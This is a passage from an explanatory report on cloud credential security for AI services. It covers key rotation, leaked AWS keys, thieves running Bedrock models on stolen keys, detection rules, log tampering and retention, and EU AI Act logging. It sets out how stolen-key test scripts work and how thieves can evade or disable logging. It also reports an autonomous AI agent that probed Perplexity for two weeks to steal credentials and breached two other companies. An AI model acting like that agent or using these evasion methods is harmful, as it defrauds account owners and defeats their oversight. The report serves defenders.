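5. Wait long enough for every program that might need the key to run. A monthly report could take weeks to fail.
6. Delete the first key.

Tenable advises disabling the old key before deleting it, even if step 3 shows no recent use. If the old key is still being used after every known program has switched to the new one, either the owner has forgotten a program or someone else has the key, so a routine replacement can uncover a theft.

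Cloudflare, which runs network and storage services for websites, skipped the third step in March 2025. *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) describes how engineers replaced the credentials that connect R2, its file-storage service, to the underlying storage system. They installed the new credentials at 20:19 UTC but left an option out of the command, so the credentials went to a development copy of the service. At 20:37 they deleted the old credentials without checking which ones the live service was using.

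The deletion spread slowly, and errors began only at 21:38. For the next 67 minutes, every attempt to store a file failed, as did about 35% of attempts to read one. The engineers suspected that the new credentials were also spreading slowly, so they created another set and again installed it on the wrong copy. They took 58 minutes to find the cause and nine more to fix it. Cloudflare now logs the last characters of the active credential's ID, and its staff must check that they match the new credential before deleting the old one.

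More frequent rotation creates more opportunities for such mistakes. A company with fifty keys on a 90-day schedule makes about 200 replacements a year. If one in a hundred goes wrong, rotation causes about two outages a year. Software that carries out the same steps each time should make fewer mistakes, and it also makes a short schedule easier to follow.

### When several applications share a key

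If five applications share one key, the owner has to update all five before disabling the key. The last-use time is recorded for the key as a whole, so a recent time shows that some application still uses it but not which one.

AWS allows each user at most two access keys at once, according to TechTarget's *Rotate AWS access keys to boost cloud security*. Suppose four applications have moved to the new key and a fifth still uses the old one when the owner learns that a thief has the new key. The owner has to delete one of the two keys before creating a third, and deleting either interrupts at least one application.

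Even a single application's key can be hard to replace because developers copy it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analysed data that attackers had stolen from 6,943 machines through poisoned npm packages. Each working credential appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files and software build output. GitGuardian argues that many teams leave leaked credentials alone because they cannot reliably replace them without breaking something.

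Separate keys let the owner move one application at a time to a new key, and each key has its own last-use time. Anthropic recommends separate keys for at least development, testing and production.

### What a 90-day schedule saves

If an owner replaces a key every *T* days and a thief copies it at a random moment, the copy stays valid for another *T*/2 days on average. A 90-day schedule gives the thief 45 days on average and 90 at most.

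In hrbrmstr's decoy study, thieves used stolen credentials within seconds. On 29 August 2026, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of canary credentials, and 19 calls to Amazon Bedrock followed within ten seconds. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels took one credential and called Bedrock ten seconds later. An owner would have to replace a key every 20 seconds to reduce the average remaining life of a stolen key to ten seconds.

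hrbrmstr gives the delay before a Bedrock call only for these two thefts, which account for 18 of the 53 stolen credentials. AWS refused all the calls because the decoys carried a rule denying everything, so the study doesn't show how long thieves would have used a real key. How soon thieves try a key also depends on where it leaks. In a separate test described by the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security-monitoring project, strangers tried AWS keys within minutes of their being posted on GitHub, but took days to try keys left elsewhere. Even a delay of days is short compared with 45 days.

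Clutch's argument is about how soon a thief first uses a key, but the owner's loss depends on how long the thief can keep using it. Suppose the owner would notice the theft and cancel the key after *D* days anyway. If *D* is no longer than *T*, the chance that a scheduled replacement comes first is *D*/*T*. When it does, it saves *D*/2 days on average. The expected saving is therefore

*D*/*T* × *D*/2 = *D*²/(2*T*).

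If *D* is longer than *T*, a scheduled replacement always comes first, and the saving is *D* − *T*/2.

| Time until the owner would cancel the key anyway | Average saving from a 90-day schedule | Time the thief still has |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 53 seconds | almost 8 hours |
| 1 day | 8 minutes | almost 1 day |
| 30 days | 5 days | 25 days |
| 784 days | 739 days | 45 days |

The first row matches the fastest LLMjacking case. At $35 a second, 53 seconds comes to about $1,900, less than 0.2% of the bill of nearly $1 million. The last row uses the median time that the working credentials found in Truffle Security's search of GitHub had been public. If a theft goes unnoticed that long, scheduled rotation cuts the thief's access time by 94%.

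The calculation holds only if the thief cannot also copy the replacement key. An intruder who still controls the server can copy it, and so can anyone reading a web page that publishes the key. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) traced working credentials through nine snapshots of the web and found that they stayed public for an average of 12 months. A site that exposed its key for 12 months and replaced it every 90 days would publish about four keys.

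### Leaked keys that still worked years later

The strongest evidence for scheduled rotation comes from keys that nobody replaced. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) re-tested 10,616 AWS key pairs that had appeared in public code, datasets and other files over the previous four years. All of them worked when Truffle Security first found them, and 9,308 (88%) still worked on 10 August 2026.

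The researchers linked 817 of the working keys to businesses, and 768 of those gave full control of a company's AWS account. Of the 768, 526 were root keys, whose permissions cannot be restricted, and 242 belonged to users with administrator rights. Anyone holding either kind can switch on AI models, as the thieves in Google's cases did.

AWS let the researchers see when 2,903 working keys were created. Their median age was 1,831 days, or about five years. A 90-day schedule would have replaced a key that old 20 times. Only 398 of the keys, or 13.7%, had a newer key alongside them. Some of those are probably unfinished rotations, where the owner created the second key but never deleted the first. The 13.7% doesn't measure how many owners rotate their keys, because a properly replaced key would no longer work and so could not be among the 2,903.

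As eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* (2026) points out, the survey does not establish that attackers used any of the keys. Many of the accounts look abandoned. Among the accounts whose spending the researchers could read, the median bill for July was three cents, though nine bills exceeded $10,000. The owner of a forgotten account won't follow a rotation schedule, so for these keys an expiry date that the host enforces would help more than a rule that someone has to remember.

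Replacing keys when there is evidence of a leak had also failed for some of them. AWS attaches a restriction called AWSCompromisedKeyQuarantine to users whose keys it finds in public. Of the 7,590 working keys that belonged to ordinary users, 929 (12%) had this restriction. For 112 of those, it was a version that AWS stopped applying in 2023, so their owners had done nothing for about three years after AWS warned them. The restriction limits a key without cancelling it and still permits many damaging actions, according to *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* (Constantin, 2026).

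Security specialists can also be slow to revoke leaked credentials. According to *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days*, a leaked administrator credential for the US cybersecurity agency's GitHub account still worked two days after KrebsOnSecurity reported it. Thieves would have had ample time to use the credential.

### Scanners that find keys in public code

Automatic scanning lets providers block leaked keys without waiting for the owner to act. Since August 2024, GitHub has forwarded any Claude keys it finds in public repositories to Anthropic, which cancels them and notifies the owners (GitHub, 2024). Google says it also detects leaked keys and blocks them from the Gemini API (Tech Newsday, *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access*).

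GitHub can also stop a developer from publishing code that contains a recognisable key. Keys from new providers often get through because protection takes time to cover their formats. GitGuardian describes this delay when discussing the 113,000 DeepSeek keys it found in public code in 2025. It counted 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services that year, 81% more than in 2024.

Most leaked credentials remain valid despite these efforts. In *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, Leon tracked 10,000 credentials from public GitHub repositories for a month. Truffle Security followed more than 22,000 from GitLab and Bitbucket, and GitGuardian retests credentials that were valid when it found them in earlier years.

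| Survey | Credentials | Time since discovery or leak | Still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leon | 10,000 from GitHub | 31 days | 74% |
| Truffle Security | more than 22,000 from GitLab and Bitbucket | 6 months | 80.9% |
| GitGuardian | found working in 2025 | up to about a year | 77% |
| GitGuardian | found working in 2022 | about 3 to 4 years | 64% |

These rates cover credentials of every kind. Truffle Security's set includes OpenAI keys, but the 80.9% rate combines them with other credentials. Claude keys exposed on public GitHub should do much better, since Anthropic cancels them without waiting for the owner.

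Leon found that owners who cancelled a key most often did so within three days. GitGuardian's re-tests fit that pattern. Nearly 70% of its 2022 credentials still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% a year later, so fewer than one in ten of the remaining credentials stopped working during that year. Owners seem to cancel keys either almost at once or hardly ever, and scheduled rotation would help most in the second case.

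GitGuardian found 24,008 credentials in public settings files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, and only 8.8% worked when it found them. This much lower figure isn't comparable with the rates in the table, which are calculated only from credentials that worked when found.

Scanners of public code also miss many leaks. GitGuardian reports that 28% of the incidents it recorded inside companies in 2025 came entirely from places such as chat messages and support tickets. Researcher Silas Cutler's KeyDrop project searches the wider web and reports the keys it finds, according to Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys*. None of these scanners would detect a thief copying a settings file directly from a server, as the machines in the decoy study did.

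An owner can get evidence of that kind of theft by storing a decoy, or canary, credential in the same file as the real keys. Any use of it is a strong sign that someone has copied the file. If the thief tests the decoy as quickly as hrbrmstr observed, the owner learns within seconds that the real keys need cancelling, and software could cancel them automatically. The decoy gives no warning if the thief uses only the real keys, so hrbrmstr also recommends short-lived keys and a rotation schedule.

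## What request logs reveal and what they expose

When a thief uses a real key and ignores any decoys, the evidence is in the request logs. Those logs can also help an intruder, especially if they include prompts and answers, so whether they are worth keeping depends on what they contain and how well the owner protects them.

### What a useful log entry contains

When the retailer's assistant answers a shopper, the host could write a usage log entry like this one, which leaves out the text of the conversation.

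| Field | Example | What it helps the owner find out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:03:07 UTC | when a theft began |
| Request number | 81,204 | which entries in other logs describe the same request |
| Key identifier | key-0417 | which key to cancel |
| Tenant | retailer | who pays |
| Model and adapter version | base model, retail-chat, file fingerprint | whether someone replaced the adapter's weights |
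| Tokens | 2,000 input (1,500 of them cached), 300 output | what the request cost |
| Source address | the retailer's first server | whether the request came from a known machine |
| Client | name and version of the calling software | whether the usual program sent it |
| Decision and reason | admitted | what a thief tried and failed to do |

The key identifier in a log entry does not grant access. If the host logged the key itself, anyone able to read the log could use it. A gateway needs to record which virtual key was used and the request number, because the provider's log entry shows only the gateway's provider key.

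A drop in the share of cached tokens can also reveal a stolen key. The retailer's assistant begins every prompt with the same instructions, so the host normally finds about three-quarters of the input in its cache. If someone resold access to the key, the buyers would send different text, and the cached share would fall even if the number of requests stayed the same.

Some request log fields are easy to forge. In the decoy study by hrbrmstr, the thieves' script sent between 43 and 473 false client names per run, including the names of well-known AI companies' web crawlers. The source address is harder to fake but can still mislead. After one theft, the call to Amazon Bedrock came from a machine that had never contacted the decoy servers, so blocking the address that took the credential would not have stopped the call.

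### Amazon's two kinds of record

Amazon records activity in a service called CloudTrail. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, these records show who called which model, when, from what address and with what software. When an answer is streamed, or sent piece by piece, CloudTrail adds a second event with the token counts once the answer is complete. An owner who counts both events as requests will see traffic double when an application switches to streaming, and may mistake the increase for theft.

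Customers must turn on the content log separately in each region, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. A company that turns it on only in Virginia won't have the text of requests a thief sends through Tokyo. Amazon fills in every field except an optional one for the caller's own labels, such as a team name. A thief can write anything in that field, so an investigator should identify callers by the identity that Amazon records.

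| | Activity records | Content log |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | yes, for ordinary model calls | no |
| Identifies the caller by | key identifier, user or role, address and software | user or role |
| Token counts | in the extra event for streamed answers | yes |
| Prompts and answers | no | yes |
| Kept for | 90 days, or longer if the customer sets up a permanent copy | as long as the customer keeps the files |

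The 90-day period comes from AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, which describes how thieves abuse Bedrock.

Bedrock has a second endpoint, bedrock-mantle, that accepts requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* states that CloudTrail doesn't record model calls there unless the customer turns this on and pays for it, and the content log doesn't cover the endpoint. A thief whose credential works at bedrock-mantle could therefore run models in an account with default settings without either log recording the calls. The charges would still appear on the bill, and CloudTrail would record a request for the list of models.

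### How thieves test a stolen credential

In October 2026 the monitoring company Datadog published an analysis of programs that check whether stolen AWS credentials can run models. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) analyzes a script that runs this check on every credential in a list.

1. It asks AWS which account and user the credential belongs to.
2. It requests the list of available models in each of several regions.
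3. It sends the single word "ping" to a small, cheap model and limits the answer to four tokens.
4. If any model answers, it saves the credential as usable. An optional setting then checks how much promotional credit the account has left.

Like one-token test requests, these calls succeed and cost almost nothing, so neither a spending alert nor a search for errors will find them. The sequence is much easier to recognise than any single call, because few working applications look up their own identity, list models in several regions and then request four tokens.

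Anthropic requires new Bedrock customers to submit a form describing their intended use before they call its models. The script also recognises the error returned when an account hasn't submitted this form. It then stops trying Claude models in that region but continues with other companies' models.

*Одно слово «ping» открывает хакерам чужие нейросети* (Antipov, 2026) adds figures from Datadog, which saw similar activity at 12 organisations in 30 days, most often as requests for model lists across regions. In one case the attackers obtained the lists, but AWS refused their calls to Claude. Servers linked to another tool, KMON_NOC, had tried to harvest credentials from more than 80 Datadog customers since 31 August. These figures show that the tests happen, but not how common they are, because they don't include how many organisations Datadog was watching or how many thefts succeeded.

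### Turning the signs into alerts

The search company Elastic publishes a rule that detects part of this sequence. *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* raises an alert when the same long-lived AWS key is used to list the models and then run one within 15 minutes. The rule excludes temporary credentials because most legitimate programs on Bedrock use them. Elastic expects false alarms from developers trying out Bedrock with a long-lived key.

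The rule can miss a stolen key or detect it late. It counts only successful calls, so it would have raised no alert in the case where AWS refused the calls to Claude, unless a call to another model had succeeded. It covers only Bedrock's ordinary endpoint, and a thief who already knows a model's name can call it without using the list. The rule runs every ten minutes, and in that time a thief spending $35 a second could run up a $21,000 bill. It can help find a stolen key before heavy use begins, but a budget cap has to limit the damage in the meantime.

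Other alerts compare each key's usage with its own past usage, or baseline. The retailer's assistant sends about 1,900 requests a day, or 80 an hour. If the host raises an alert when a key makes three times its usual number of requests in an hour, a thief sending 17 requests a second, the rate in Google's fastest case, would trigger the alert within 15 seconds. A thief sending 100 an hour would not. But if those were coding requests costing $0.42 each, the thief would add $42 an hour to the bill for a key whose requests normally cost less than $2 an hour. An alert based on cost as well as requests would catch this thief.

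A key's first request to a given model, from a given country or through a given client is also worth checking. Antipov reports that Datadog advises watching above all for accounts that have never used AI and suddenly start listing models. Any model call from such an account is unusual, so no detailed baseline is needed.

Each test also produces false alarms. If a host tests 10,000 keys every hour and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it gets 240 false alarms a day. Requiring two such tests to flag a key at the same time would cut that to about one every four days if the tests were independent. They rarely are, because a software update can change the model, the client and the number of requests at once. Requiring two flags still reduces false alarms, but it also delays the alert for a thief who triggers only one.

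Truffle Security found a budget alert, the simplest kind of alert, for only 9.5% of the leaked AWS keys it re-tested in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys*.

### How Perplexity noticed an intruder

On 2 December 2026 Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had spent two weeks trying to steal its cloud credentials so that the attacker could run models on Bedrock. Markovic (2026), in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*, reports that a few throwaway accounts began probing quietly in late October. On 2 November the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. This averages 62 a second, so the reported rate of more than 200 a second must have been a brief peak.

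Perplexity's agent product detected the probing in the company's application logs and reported it to the security team. ThreatRoundup's *One Prompt, 276 Tasks* (2026) dates the start of the probing to 2 November, when newly registered accounts began testing features that fetch content from outside addresses. The quiet probing therefore seems to have gone unnoticed for several days, although Perplexity may have linked it to the attack only afterwards.

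The attacker used more than 40 email accounts and about 290 network addresses. If the agent had spread the 48,000 requests evenly over the addresses, each would have sent about 13 a minute, which could pass for a busy user. The pattern was clearer in the failures. The agent tried 28,000 possible endpoints, and CloudTrail recorded 3,681 failed attempts to open more than 3,300 differently named files over 14 hours. That is only about four a minute, but an ordinary program has the correct names of its own files and rarely fails so often.

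Perplexity concluded from its records that the agent had opened no private files. A customer can conclude this only if it records successful attempts as well as failed ones. AWS classes opening stored files as a high-volume activity, which CloudTrail doesn't record by default, so Perplexity had probably turned this recording on beforehand.

Perplexity says its checks on outgoing requests and on permissions blocked every attempt. The company is crediting one of its own products, and outsiders cannot check how long a person reading the same logs would have taken. Even so, the account shows that records of refused requests, though they did not stop this attack, can reveal an attempted theft before any credential is lost.

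Perplexity learned much more from the attacker's records than from its own. More than 10,000 files on the attacker's server were open to anyone. They included the agent's progress notes, with 37 lines of attack marked as dead ends. The files also showed that the agent had broken into two other companies, which Perplexity then warned.

### What a thief can hide

A thief whose key permits only inference cannot change the owner's logs, but one with an administrator's credential and enough permissions can turn off the content log. The owner will then never learn what the thief asked the models to do. In Sysdig's 2024 case, the thieves first checked the logging settings.

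CloudTrail records changes to Bedrock's settings by default, including when someone turns off model invocation logging. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* reproduces an Elastic rule that raises an alert when the logging settings change, and advises owners to let only a few administrators change them. If an intruder turns off logging and deletes the permanent copy of the activity records, AWS's own 90-day history should still show the most recent changes and ordinary model calls.

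An intruder may prefer to leave the content log running. VPN Central's *Researchers outline eight AWS Bedrock attack paths that could expose enterprise data* reports a warning from the security company XM Cyber that someone who can read the stored log, or redirect it, can quietly collect every prompt the victim sends. Amazon accepts only log destinations in the same account and region, so an intruder who redirects the log would have to send it to storage inside the victim's account and copy the text from there.

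A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. The host computes a hash for each entry, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if any part of the input changes. Each hash also covers the one before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ),

where *e*ₙ is the new entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. If a thief alters entry 400 in a log of 1,000, hash 400 no longer matches. Correcting it makes hash 401 wrong, and so on to the end of the log.

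A thief who can rewrite the whole log can recompute all 601 hashes. The host therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to a place the thief cannot reach, such as a separate account with its own administrators. If it does so every minute, the thief can secretly change only the entries written since the last copy. At 32 bytes each, the copies add up to 46 kilobytes a day. AWS offers a version of this for CloudTrail, signing a summary of the log files every hour and linking each summary to the previous one.

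The chain cannot show a request that the host never recorded. If a thief stops the logging program before using the key, the chain will be valid but incomplete. Consecutive request numbers help if a different program assigns them, because missing entries leave a gap in the numbering. The owner can also compare the token count in the log with the count on the bill.

### The case for keeping the text

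Only the text of the prompts and answers can show what a thief used a stolen key for, so Elastic tells investigators to look it up after an alert. A victim may also need this text to show the police or its provider that someone else sent the requests.

Providers want to keep the text of requests to recognise misuse by customers with valid accounts. Anthropic, for example, relied partly on prompts to link accounts to each other. A host can instead check each request automatically while processing it and store only the verdict. This works when a single request is harmful by itself, but it works poorly when the purpose becomes clear only from thousands of requests that each look harmless. Keeping fingerprints of prompts can reduce the problem, but a simple fingerprint will not match reworded versions of the same prompt.

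Supporters of zero retention, under which the host deletes the text as soon as it has answered, point out that intruders cannot steal deleted text. They also argue that the customer often has no right to share the text. A clinic's prompts, for example, are about patients who never dealt with the model host.

Part of the disagreement is about how long to keep logs. Suppose the retailer's host keeps the text of all 1,900 daily requests for a fixed period. The table compares the evidence left when the owner discovers a theft with the amount an intruder could take from the log in one break-in.

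| Text kept for | Left from an 8-hour theft | Left from a 3-week theft | Left from a 784-day theft | Retailer's requests exposed in a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | none | none | none | none |
| 7 days | all | the last third | the last 1% | 13,300 |
| 30 days | all | all | the last 4% | 57,000 |
| 180 days | all | all | the last 23% | 342,000 |

Keeping request logs for 180 days instead of 30 multiplies the exposure by six and helps only with thefts that go unnoticed for more than a month. Usage logs, which expose much less, can cover those longer periods.

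The large providers' published terms in 2025 were close to the middle of this range. OpenAI kept text from its API for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and customers could apply for zero retention. Google kept text from the paid Gemini API for 55 days for the same purpose. Anthropic could keep text that its systems had flagged as breaking the rules for up to two years.

A court can override a provider's retention limit. In May 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve outputs it would otherwise have deleted, and the order applied until September. OpenAI said that API customers with zero retention were unaffected.

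### Logs that strangers could read

Leaked logs provide the best evidence of the privacy risk. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database on the open internet that required no password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories and API keys in readable form. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it, but Wiz could not tell whether anyone else had found it first. One mistake exposed both the conversations and the credentials because DeepSeek had written them into the same log.

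Logs can also leak because a platform and its customers each assume the other is protecting the logs. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) studied small AI applications that developers publish on the model-sharing platforms Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope. The platforms tell developers to store their keys in a protected setting, which the application reads when it starts. If the application prints the key, for example while reporting an error, the platform copies it into the application's running log.

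On Hugging Face, anyone could read the request logs of any public application. The site showed the button for opening a log only to the developer, but any user could get a credential from a public interface and open the log with it. Replicate's logs were also open, but reading one required a random 26-character identifier, so in practice only logs that developers had shared were at risk. On ModelScope, only administrators could read the logs.

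Gu and colleagues collected 972,546 public applications and checked whether each program passed secrets from the protected setting to a print or logging command. They flagged 936 applications, only about one in a thousand, that had followed the platform's advice and could still leak a credential through an open log. Manual checks confirmed many of these, but the total includes unconfirmed cases. The same logs could contain other people's prompts, because many users share one running copy of an application.

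None of the three platforms effectively removed secrets from logs. Hugging Face hid only its own credentials, which start with "hf_". GitHub's build service, by contrast, automatically hides any secret a developer has registered with it.

A company's own content log can also collect secrets, because people paste keys into prompts. CraftedSignal (2026) describes an Elastic rule that searches Bedrock's content logs for AWS keys, private keys and GitHub credentials. The rule finds a secret only after it has been logged, so the owner has to replace it. A gateway could remove keys with a recognisable prefix before writing the log entry, but it would miss ordinary passwords.

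Intruders also look for logs. Warp, which Read and McCarthy list among the October 2026 victims, disclosed a breach that exposed logs of AI agents' work.

A host can keep a usage log for a year but the text of requests for only 30 days, and encrypt the text with a separate key that few people hold. It can also make the log tamper-evident and still delete the text. Each usage entry would include a hash of the text combined with a random number, and the host would delete both the text and the number on schedule. Until then, anyone checking the log could confirm that the text was genuine. Afterwards, the log's hash chain would still be valid, but nobody could use the hash to test guesses about the text. Some customers would still want no text stored at all, and for a clinic that may be the right choice.

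### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetimes. The records must help trace situations in which the system could cause harm. The system's provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

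Whether the duty applies depends on how the model is used, not on who hosts it. It would probably not cover the retailer's customer-service assistant, but it would cover a recruitment company that used the same base model to rank applicants. If the host kept no records, the recruitment company would have to record the events itself, for example at its gateway. AWS's 90-day history would also be too short, so a company relying on CloudTrail for these records would need a permanent copy.

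The Act requires logs of events, but generally not the full text of every prompt. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. European data protection law, by contrast, allows a company to keep personal data only for as long as it needs it.

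For high-risk uses such as recruitment, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the lawmakers moved the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.
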